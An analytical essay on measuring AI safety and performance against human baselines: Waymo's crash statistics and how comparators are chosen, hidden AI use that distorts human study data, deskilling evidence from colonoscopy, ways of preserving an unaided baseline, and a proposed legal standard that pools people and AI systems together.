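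Most of that gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around San Francisco, including Oakland, because official mileage figures were available for it. Waymo's cars drove mainly within the city, where streets are busier, and Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drove most. The 35% reduction that IIHS reported for San Francisco therefore probably understates the cars' advantage over people driving on the same streets. The area's official mileage also jumped by 29% between 2023 and 2024, possibly because of an error, and this increase lowered the calculated human crash rate.

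Waymo stays well ahead even with a pessimistic benchmark for San Francisco. Using the IIHS injury rate there, which is about 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes, would lower Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to 71%.

The IIHS method depends on judgement. Teoh and colleagues argue that their count is conservative, since many of the crashes they considered reportable had no sign of police involvement. But they also rejected about 90 incidents that involved the police in some way. Counting every incident with police involvement would have given about 180 crashes instead of 159. The study is also not completely independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's published mileage, and two of its authors had helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind.

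### Which human drivers?

Waymo and IIHS both compare the cars with all local drivers. Waymo's main reason is that this shows how its cars affect current road safety, and researchers have usually assessed new safety technology this way. Its other reason is that an analyst cannot calculate a separate rate for sober drivers. Police reports may reveal that a driver was drunk, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drive.

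The obvious objection is that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept this. Their benchmark represents how people actually drive rather than how well they could, and they caution that a crash rate lower than people's does not by itself make a car "safe".

The objection matters more when the cars' crash rate is closer to the human average. As a rough illustration, suppose impaired and distracted drivers cause 40% of injury crashes but drive only 10% of the miles. The remaining drivers' rate would be two-thirds of the average, or 2.51 on Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would still be 73% below it. For the other drivers to match Waymo, the impaired and distracted group would have to cause about 84% of injury crashes. In the IIHS result for San Francisco, however, two-thirds of the human rate is 1.60, almost the same as the cars' 1.56, so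 Waymo would have no clear advantage over attentive, sober drivers by that measure.

Ride-hail drivers seem a more natural comparison because they do the same job as a robotaxi. Chen and Shladover compared early driverless trips in San Francisco with Uber's record there in 2020. Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars had 14.1. Waymo had only 14 crashes in about a million miles, so its true rate could have been anywhere from half to one and a half times Uber's. These rates are far above those in the IIHS study because they include very minor crashes.

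The same paper shows that the comparison depends heavily on which ride-hail record an analyst uses. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 44 crashes in about 727,000 driverless miles, or 61 per million. That is about four times Uber's rate. But research sponsored by Cruise estimated that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 65 times per million. By that estimate, Cruise's cars crashed slightly less often than human drivers. Chen and Shladover suspected that the higher estimate counted some crashes twice. The Uber figure may be too low, since drivers do not always report crashes to the company. Uber and its competitor Lyft have since withheld much of their data, and Waymo says it does not use this comparator because public figures are lacking.

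Another option is to compare Waymo with people who drive the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues) makes this comparison using insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. The human data came from the reinsurer Swiss Re and covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles (Musselwhite, 2024, *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles*).

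| Human comparator | Reduction in property damage claims | Reduction in bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

Changing the comparator makes little difference here. The figures imply that the newer cars' claim rates were only about 14% lower than average for property damage and 20% lower for injuries. The use of liability claims is a larger difference from Waymo's other results. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes these claims as a proxy for collisions that the insured driver caused. If another car hits a robotaxi from behind, the collision would normally not add to the robotaxi's liability record, but it would still count in Waymo's crash rate.

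To estimate the effect of allowing robotaxis, a city needs a somewhat different comparison group from any of these. Waymo states that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance. That is the number of crashes prevented only if average local drivers would otherwise have driven all those miles. Some passengers would have taken a train, and some miles are empty trips between customers. At the published rates, Waymo's cars could drive up to 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced without increasing injury crashes. But a ride that replaces a train journey adds some risk, and one that keeps a drunk person from driving may prevent far more harm than the average ride.

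### What crash types show without mileage

Most driverless car companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) attributes 68% of the federal crash reports to Waymo and about 49% of an industry association's total driverless miles. The two shares appear to come from different years, so they do not establish Waymo's crash rate or whether it is unusually high.

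*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. The study compares 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, involving all the companies that file federal reports, with a national sample of human crashes. A language model sorted the written descriptions into crash types. Jang then compared the mixes under several definitions of a serious or reportable crash, and accepted a difference only if it appeared under all of them.

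Two differences passed this test. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. The second finding is less certain because the federal data have no separate field for checking the language model's classification of these crashes.

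A crash type's share of all crashes does not show whether its rate is high or low. In Waymo's own figures, crashes between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another account for 48% of its injury crashes but only 17% of those expected from human drivers. Yet Waymo has 48% fewer of these crashes per mile than expected from human drivers. Their share is larger because the reduction in other types is even greater. An analyst without mileage figures might wrongly conclude that Waymo has a problem with front-to-rear crashes.

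Crash reports are more informative when they show what each vehicle did. Every ordinary rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. This could mean that they rarely run into others or that they brake abruptly and get hit more often. The IIHS study, which has mileage for Waymo, supports the first explanation. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. They also appeared to be rear-ended 40% less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

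Jang also identifies several traps in the federal data:

- Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company.
- Companies often tow a driverless car because it cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When only the other vehicle's tow counts, no reversing crashes remain in the serious group.
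- Driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. This accounts for about 42% of the difference between the shares of driverless and human crashes that cause an injury.

The last of these also affects comparisons per mile. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes involved an empty car. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public but is not evidence of better driving. The airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, so the 82% reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty seats are not the main reason for Waymo's good record.

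### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a more demanding standard than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer overall than they would otherwise be. The first aim excludes the drunk and distracted drivers in Waymo's benchmark. The second requires comparing overall road safety with and without the vehicles in use.

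No crash database has a category for careful and competent drivers. A regulator could estimate their crash rate by removing crashes that involved drink, speeding or phone use, but would still have to guess how many miles the remaining drivers covered. Excluding everyone who caused a crash would be circular, and would leave out careful drivers who made a mistake.

The alternative is to consider one situation at a time, as courts do when they judge a human driver. Waymo does something similar when it tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the developing danger. It has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests do not require mileage data, but the results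 depend on how realistic the simulation is and on the reaction time assumed for a careful driver.

A good average safety record does not show whether a car drove carefully on a particular occasion. US investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo's cars have 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, but this crash should be judged by whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside that school.

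Chen and Shladover reviewed US federal vehicle standards in early 2024 and found that they did not cover how automated cars drive. They mentioned a proposal that a company should not be liable if its car reduced risk as an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have, but found it unclear how anyone would test this. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before release, through a process meant to show that they pose no unreasonable risk. This process is separate from its crash statistics, which Waymo does not claim prove that the cars are safe enough.

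### What does not carry over to general-purpose models

A mile means much the same whether a person or a computer is driving, but general-purpose models have no comparable unit. Crashes are also much easier to notice than bad advice, because they leave damage and give the other driver a reason to complain. NHTSA could estimate the number of unreported crashes from insurance records and a telephone survey, and Waymo's cars have sensors that record nearly every contact. Errors in advice go unnoticed whether they come from a person or a model. Suppose people and a model make mistakes at the same rate, but clients discover half of the human mistakes and only a tenth of the model's. The model's recorded error rate would be a fifth of the human rate, and an analyst could not correct the comparison without knowing both discovery rates.

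Location matching works because officials record where people drive and crash. Nobody has a similar record of the questions people ask lawyers, doctors and friends, with an error rate for the answers to each kind.

Waymo also decides where its cars may go. It can limit them to mapped streets in a few cities and postpone freeway trips until it considers the cars ready. Users of a general-purpose model can ask about almost anything, so the model may be given tasks for which nobody has chosen a comparator. A model that only prepares simple tax returns would be more like a robotaxi. Its developer could turn away complicated returns, and tax audits would provide a record of how well people prepare the kind it accepts.

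## How the human comparison changes once people use AI

An audit can count the errors in people's tax returns, but it rarely shows whether a chatbot helped prepare them. As more people use AI, the record of human performance can change in four ways, even if the model being tested stays the same.

| Change in people's work | Effect on the human record | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| People get help from AI | Scores usually rise on tasks that AI does well | Keystroke logs show pasted text, and the same people score differently under supervision |
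| Unaided people become hard to recruit | The remaining volunteers and tasks are no longer typical | People decline to take part, withhold tasks or leave more tasks unfinished when they can't use AI |
| Unaided skill declines | People make more errors without AI | The same people do worse than before on comparable cases |
| People keep only the cases AI cannot do | The overall error rate rises | Easy cases disappear from people's workload, but their error rate on a fixed set of cases stays the same |

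These changes can hide one another. If tax preparers make 20% more errors on their own than they used to, but quietly use a model that removes a sixth of those errors, their firm's error rate will not change.

### AI help that nobody recorded

Researchers often recruit people for human baselines on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, which pay members of the public for short online tasks. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls these platforms essential to such research but warns of growing doubts about their data.

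Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated an earlier summarising task on MTurk in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the crowd workers were already using language models. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up on Prolific, estimated the share at about a third.

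Later estimates of AI use in online surveys range from under 1% to 83.7%. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, 8% of those on Prolific and 83.7% of those on MTurk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one lab found signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool, so it had an interest in the result. Because estimates vary so much, researchers have to check each new sample instead of relying on a figure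 from another study.

Simple countermeasures have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none for using it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

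Hidden AI use can greatly raise the human scores a model is compared with. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had outside help, probably from AI. Those participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. If every AI user had a 1.5 standard deviation advantage, a model that matched the median unaided person would be at the 46th percentile of a sample in which 9% used AI, and at the 14th percentile if 84% did.

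Participants' use of AI can also make human performance look worse than it is. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of other participants. The suspected users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

Missing labels can distort the comparison even when nobody cheats. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared panels of people with and without AI help, taking each panel's most common answer. Some older responses had no label for AI help, so the software counted them as unaided. On one set of questions, this gave the unaided panels about seven responses per question and the assisted panels about three. Larger panels are more accurate, so AI help appeared to make people less accurate. For example, if unaided people are right 70% of the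 time and assisted people 75%, a majority of seven unaided people will be right 87% of the time and a majority of three assisted people only 84%. The researchers noticed the mistake and removed the older data.

### Volunteers who won't work without AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into the recruitment problem when it tried to repeat a study of software developers. The first study enlisted 16 developers, according to Fortune, and ran from February to June 2025. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI.

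METR started a second study that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The larger problem was that the sample had changed. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

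A few such tasks can account for most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would halve the total time, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving will be only 10%. The same selection makes unaided people look too good in a comparison with a model, because it leaves out the work they do slowly on their own.

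METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 between the two studies. Becker and colleagues believe that developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed. Randomly assigning developers different pay rates would help separate the two explanations and show how much an unaided comparison group now costs.

### Whether unaided skill declines

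The best-known evidence of declining skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their performance is how often they find at least one per examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

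In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI. On days when they used the AI, the rate was 25.3%. Whether the doctors appear to do better with AI therefore depends on whether an analyst compares that rate with their unaided results from before or after it arrived.

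| Unaided comparator | Its detection rate | AI-assisted rate divided by this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% | 0.89 |
| After the AI arrived, on days without it | 22.4% | 1.13 |

Doctors using AI found adenomas 11% less often than they had before they started using it, but 13% more often than they did on days without it during the same period. Both differences could be due to chance. Still, a randomised trial makes only the second comparison, so part of the benefit it measures could come from doctors doing worse without AI than they used to.

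The decline in unaided detection is harder to dismiss as chance, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59. Age matters because the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, and a busier schedule might also have made the doctors less thorough.

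Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was about the same as their rate before AI.

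Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become less attentive without losing any skill. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, which would have given old habits time to return. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

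*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills, by Budzyń and colleagues. The Norwegian trial is a second. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better examinations. Given this evidence, an analyst should test for a decline in skill in each occupation rather than assume one.

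### When only the hard cases are left

People's error rate can rise sharply even if nobody has become worse at anything. Suppose a tax firm handles 800 easy and 200 hard returns a year. Its staff make errors on 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The firm then gives 700 of the easy returns to a model, which makes errors on 2% of them.

| Who did the work | Easy returns | Hard returns | Errors | Error rate |
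|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the model | 800 | 200 | 8 + 20 = 28 | 2.8% |
| Staff, after the model | 100 | 200 | 1 + 20 = 21 | 7.0% |
| Model | 700 | 0 | 14 | 2.0% |

The staff's error rate is now 2.5 times what it was, although their accuracy on each kind of return has not changed. The model's relative rate is 0.29 against the staff's current record and 0.71 against their old one. Its relative rate is 2.0 on easy returns, the only kind it handles. The firm's total errors have risen from 28 to 35, but a manager who looked only at this year's error rates would conclude that the model was much better than the staff and might give it more work.

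Comparing easy returns with easy returns solves the problem here. But if the model also takes the simpler returns within the "hard" group, the staff's error rate on hard returns will rise too, even if their skill hasn't declined. To check whether it has, the firm could have staff prepare a random sample of all incoming returns, including those that would normally go to the model. If their error rate on the sample is still about 2.8%, only the mix of returns they handle has changed.

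The closest evidence from real workplaces comes from software development. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The longer review times don't necessarily mean that reviewers became slower, because the code they reviewed had changed. But the study doesn't show that agents took the easy work and left people the hard cases, since agents may instead have produced code that needed more correction.

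### Ways to keep an unaided baseline

The easiest remedy is a frozen baseline, a human record fixed at a stated date. If the date is early enough, none of the four changes can affect it. The analyst should keep the cases and marking rules as well as the overall rate. If the tax firm had kept only its old overall rate of 2.8%, it could not have worked out that its staff made errors on 1% of easy returns.

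A frozen baseline keeps its original flaws. METR (2026) measures AI progress with about 230 tasks, each labelled with the time a person took or would probably take. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises how METR obtained these times. People could give up on a task, most had to stop after about eight hours, and METR averaged only the successful attempts. If half the people needed 6 hours for a task and half needed 12, METR would record 6 hours, although the true average is 9.

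A record of human performance also becomes less useful over time. Most tasks behind METR's original measure took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones as models improve, according to its progress report (2026). Models may also have seen the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reported that solutions to about a third of the tasks in one large part of the collection could be found in training data. The work itself changes too, so a record of tax preparers from before a change in the law gradually comes to describe a different job.

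Supervised testing without AI provides an up-to-date record of what people can do unaided. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that people find easy, four people answered each of 315 questions using pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, with AI, web searches and calculators banned. They got 80.3% right. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly and kept 136 of the rest, on which the same people scored 90.8%. This is a reasonable way to find easy questions, but the higher score partly reflects the selection and does not show how well people do on such questions in general.

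This was affordable because a typical answer took a minute or two. If four people each attempted 230 eight-hour tasks at $50 an hour, their pay alone would total $368,000, or about $1.1 million at METR's earlier rate of $150 an hour.

Researchers can reduce the burden by banning AI only for the skill they want to measure. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. It gave 24 experts the same AI coding assistant as the models but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This is closer than a total ban to how researchers now work, and probably makes recruitment easier. However, at least two experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, so the baseline is higher than a typical expert's performance.

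Supervision also can't recreate people who never used AI. The Polish doctors' results on days without AI showed how well they could work alone after months of using it. That is the right baseline for planning for a system failure, but it may be too low for judging whether introducing AI was a good idea.

Repeated measurement on linked tasks combines old and new records by giving successive groups of people some of the same tasks and replacing the others. Suppose unaided preparers made errors on 20% of the shared tasks in 2024, and a similar group makes errors on 25% of them in 2027. The 2027 group makes errors on 30% of the new tasks. If error rates rose by the same proportion on all tasks, the 2024 group would have made errors on 30% ÷ 1.25 = 24% of the new ones. A model with a 27% error rate on the new tasks is then better than the unaided preparers of 2027 but worse than those of 2024.

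The method depends on that assumption, and AI may well erode some skills faster than others. The method also requires researchers to keep the shared tasks secret for years and recruit unaided people every time, so it only reduces the recruitment problem.

Becker and colleagues are considering several changes to their experiment. Shorter, more intensive sessions, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to work without AI. If the researchers chose the tasks, developers couldn't withhold the ones they dread. Having each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI would also reduce withholding, but it might drive away more developers and would make real effects harder to detect.

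METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The result doesn't show how either group compares with people working without AI.

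### Comparing models with people who use AI

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that researchers should put more effort into testing people and AI together, because tests of AI alone against people alone encourage developers to replace workers. It proposes asking how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it.

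The model that performs best alone may not produce the best results when people use it. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which more accurate AI made human-AI teams perform worse because people could not predict when it would fail. Suppose one model makes 10 errors in 100 answers, but they follow a pattern and users catch 8. Another makes only 6, but they look convincing and users catch one. The second model is more accurate alone, but its users are left with 5 uncorrected errors instead of 2.

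Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests as an inexpensive first screen. Developers would then use simulated users to improve how a system works with people, and real participants would test systems close to release. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably miss much of real people's bias, fatigue and variety. For a first benchmark, they suggest giving participants real software problems under four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person and AI working at the same time, and a person and AI working at different times. The researchers would record how often participants were right to accept or overrule the AI, and would test their unaided skill before and after.

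One objection is that human participants are expensive and vary a lot. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share testing platforms, recruit online and use established methods for studying people. They acknowledge that results will depend on participants' skill with AI. Their plan to recruit online seems optimistic given Xu and Malkin's findings, since people in the "person alone" group could easily use a chatbot. It is also unclear how much changing the benchmarks would affect what companies build, because companies have commercial reasons to replace labour regardless of the benchmarks.

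For many decisions, the right comparison is with people who use AI. If a firm's preparers already use AI and the firm is considering letting a model work alone, the relevant human error rate is the preparers' rate with AI, because the firm is not considering having them work without it.

The error rate of AI-assisted people changes as their tools improve. Suppose a model makes errors on 4% of tasks and unaided people on 10%, so the model's error rate relative to theirs is 0.4. If AI help lowers people's error rate to 5%, the model's relative rate rises to 0.8, and if better tools lower people's error rate to 3%, the relative rate rises to about 1.3. A developer that reported only the latest figure would seem to have made its product worse, even though the model had not changed.

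The comparison with AI-assisted people also fails when they rely on the model being tested. Suppose a model makes errors on 30% of tasks, and its users would make errors on only 10% if they worked alone, but they accept whatever it tells them. Their assisted error rate is then 30%, so the model's error rate relative to theirs is 1, and it looks as safe as its users. Only a comparison with unaided people would show that the model has tripled their errors. This is the strongest reason to keep an unaided baseline, and the benchmark that Kulveit and colleagues propose would include one.

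An organisation that depends on AI also needs to know how its staff would cope during an outage. A hospital could learn this from occasional days without AI, as in the Polish centres, although patients might lose some benefit on those days. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would avoid that risk but would not show how well they handle the camera.

A developer can serve most of these purposes by publishing two relative rates, one against unaided people and one against people who use AI. For the first, it should state the date of the human record and how researchers prevented AI use. For the second, it should name the AI system people used, because an error rate for people with Opus 4.6 may not apply to people with Fable 5.

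## A standard that counts people and AI systems together

Once AI systems do much of an activity, the ordinary record of that activity becomes harder to interpret. If robotaxis drove half of a city's miles, the city's crash rate would describe robotaxis as much as human drivers. An analyst can keep the AI systems out of the record, for instance with a frozen baseline, or include them on purpose. A pooled standard includes them, combining the records of people and AI systems doing the same activity into one yardstick.

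In *Reasonable AI* (2025), University of Iowa law professor Diamantis proposes such a standard for lawsuits against companies whose AI injures someone. The proposal is an alternative to strict regulation and to strict liability, under which a company pays for the injuries its product causes no matter how careful it was. Diamantis thinks both would slow innovation and put domestic firms at a disadvantage.

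### The argument for pooling

The proposal rests on four steps:

1. Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with an outside benchmark of reasonable conduct, but AI has no clear comparison class to supply one.
2. Reasonable people would set too low a bar, because AI can and should outperform them on many tasks.
3. Other AI systems often cannot supply the benchmark either, because many activities have too few of them.
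4. The law should therefore use both. An algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, engaged in the same type of conduct.

For self-driving cars, the measure would be accidents per mile. A company would pay for the accidents its cars cause if their accident rate exceeded the combined rate. Below that rate, it would pay nothing, even if one of its cars malfunctioned and killed someone, as Diamantis confirmed in an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*.

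Diamantis claims three advantages for this rule. It provides a baseline even where very few comparable algorithms exist. It encourages firms to release "all and only" the algorithms that make people safer overall. It also becomes stricter as algorithms "improve and proliferate". In the preprint, Diamantis (2023) mentioned only improvement, but proliferation matters too because the spread of AI can move the standard even if no algorithm gets better.

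The second step fits poorly with the rule it is meant to support. Suppose AI systems do 1% of an activity and injure people half as often as human workers do. The combined rate is then 0.995 times the human rate. While AI remains rare, the rule applies almost exactly the benchmark that Diamantis considers too low.

The first advantage also depends on records of how people perform. Such records exist for driving, and Diamantis notes that US states already collect much of the data. But Diamantis also counts anti-competitive pricing, discriminatory hiring and privacy violations among the harms of AI. Nobody knows what share of human managers' pricing decisions involve price fixing, so a court would have no human data to include in the pool. It would also have to define the type of conduct, which is already difficult for a general-purpose model.

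### How AI's share changes the ratio

Suppose people cause injuries at a rate *h*. AI systems cause them at *R* times that rate and do a share *p* of the activity. The combined rate is

(1 − p) × h + p × R × h = h × [1 + p(R − 1)]

Dividing the AI systems' rate, R × h, by this combined rate gives

measured ratio = R / (1 + p(R − 1))

The human rate cancels out, so the measured ratio depends only on the true relative rate and AI's share. The middle row of the table uses 0.18, Waymo's relative rate for injury crashes.

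| True relative rate against people | AI share 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 1 |

As AI does more of the work, the ratio of its results to the combined standard moves towards 1, even if neither the systems nor the people change. The ratio reaches 1 when AI does everything. An 82% reduction in injury crashes would appear as a 31% reduction if Waymo's cars drove 90% of the miles.

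If only one AI system does the work alongside people, or if all the AI systems perform equally well, a standard that pools people and AI leads to the same verdict as a comparison with people alone. But it makes the difference look smaller. If AI does 90% of the work, for example, a system that injures people 50% more often than human workers do is only 3% worse than the pooled average, and a court could easily attribute that difference to chance.

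An analyst who knows the share can reverse the calculation, but doing so magnifies small errors. At a 90% share, a measured ratio of 0.91 implies a true relative rate of 0.50, while a measured ratio of 0.95 implies 0.66. Leaving a system's own record out of the pool is safer, as long as enough other activity remains to give a stable rate.

### Reference populations that contain the exposed group

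Epidemiologists face the same bias when they compare patients with a general population that includes those patients. They often ignore it, with good reason. *Deprivation-specific life tables using multivariable flexible modelling* explains that researchers who estimate cancer survival use life tables for the whole population and assume that the cancer in question causes a negligible share of all deaths.

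The bias is also small when the true ratio is close to 1. *Risk of Alzheimer's Disease in Cancer Patients* (Mezencev and Chernoff, 2020) compared deaths from Alzheimer's disease among US cancer patients with those in the general population. White patients diagnosed at 45 or older had a standardised mortality ratio of 0.97. Even if a fifth of the reference population had had cancer, correcting the ratio with the formula would lower it only to 0.96.

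Contamination also does not explain every gap between two comparators. *Is an internal comparison better than using national data* compared the death rates of people with three digestive diseases with those of matched controls and of the population of England and Wales. For inflammatory bowel disease, the ratio was 1.50 against the controls and 1.34 against the national figures. Contamination alone could produce that gap only if about 24% of the population had the disease, far more than actually do, so the national population must have differed from the controls in other ways.

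The effect can be very large when the reference population contains many people at a different level of risk. Tse, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Joint Effects of Smoking and Silicosis on Diseases to the Lungs*, followed 3,202 Hong Kong men with silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. The men in the study who had never smoked had a lung cancer mortality ratio of 0.43 compared with all Hong Kong men, including smokers, which makes silicosis look protective.

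This odd result arose because the pool included smokers, who had about five times the odds of dying from lung cancer. They raised the rate for all Hong Kong men to about three times the rate for men who had never smoked. Tse and colleagues therefore multiplied the ratio by 3.05, which gave 1.31. Only four of the never-smokers died of lung cancer, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.4. The correction factor is equivalent to the denominator of the share formula, 1 + p(R − 1), with smokers in place of AI systems. The pool changed the apparent direction of the effect because it contained a third group with a very different risk, and a second AI system can distort a comparison in the same way.

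Pooling can also distort comparisons between systems that work in different activities. *Bias in indirectly adjusted comparisons due to taking the total study population* (Greenland, 1987) describes a bias that arises when researchers use everyone in a study as the reference group, even if the exposure multiplies the risk by the same factor throughout. Suppose two AI systems each halve the human injury rate, one in an activity where AI does 90% of the work and the other in an activity where it does 10%. The ratios of their injury rates to the pooled rates for people and AI are 0.91 and 0.53, so the second system looks much safer although both are equally good relative to people. The same problem would arise within a single general-purpose model's record, since AI's share of the work is likely to be much higher in translation, say, than in nursing.

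### Rates that fall because a fleet grows

AI's share can also distort the rate itself, not just its ratio to a benchmark. Waymo gives this as a reason not to measure safety by the number of people injured per mile.

Suppose every crash involves two cars and injures two people, and every car is in one crash per million miles, whoever or whatever drives it. When people drive all the cars, a million miles of driving produces half a crash and one injured person. A small robotaxi fleet's crashes are nearly always with human-driven cars, so a million miles of its driving produces about one crash and two injured people. The fleet looks twice as dangerous as human drivers, although it is equally safe.

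As the fleet grows, more of its crashes involve two of its own cars. Each of these crashes injures two people, but over two million fleet miles instead of one. The fleet's rate falls to 1.5 injured people per million miles when it makes up half of all traffic, and to 1 when it makes up all traffic. The company could present the drop to 1 as a 50% improvement in safety, even though its cars crash as often as before.

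In the example, all traffic together has one injured person per million miles at every stage. Under a pooled standard, a court that compared the fleet's injured people per mile with that figure would find an equally safe fleet negligent until the fleet had replaced every human driver.

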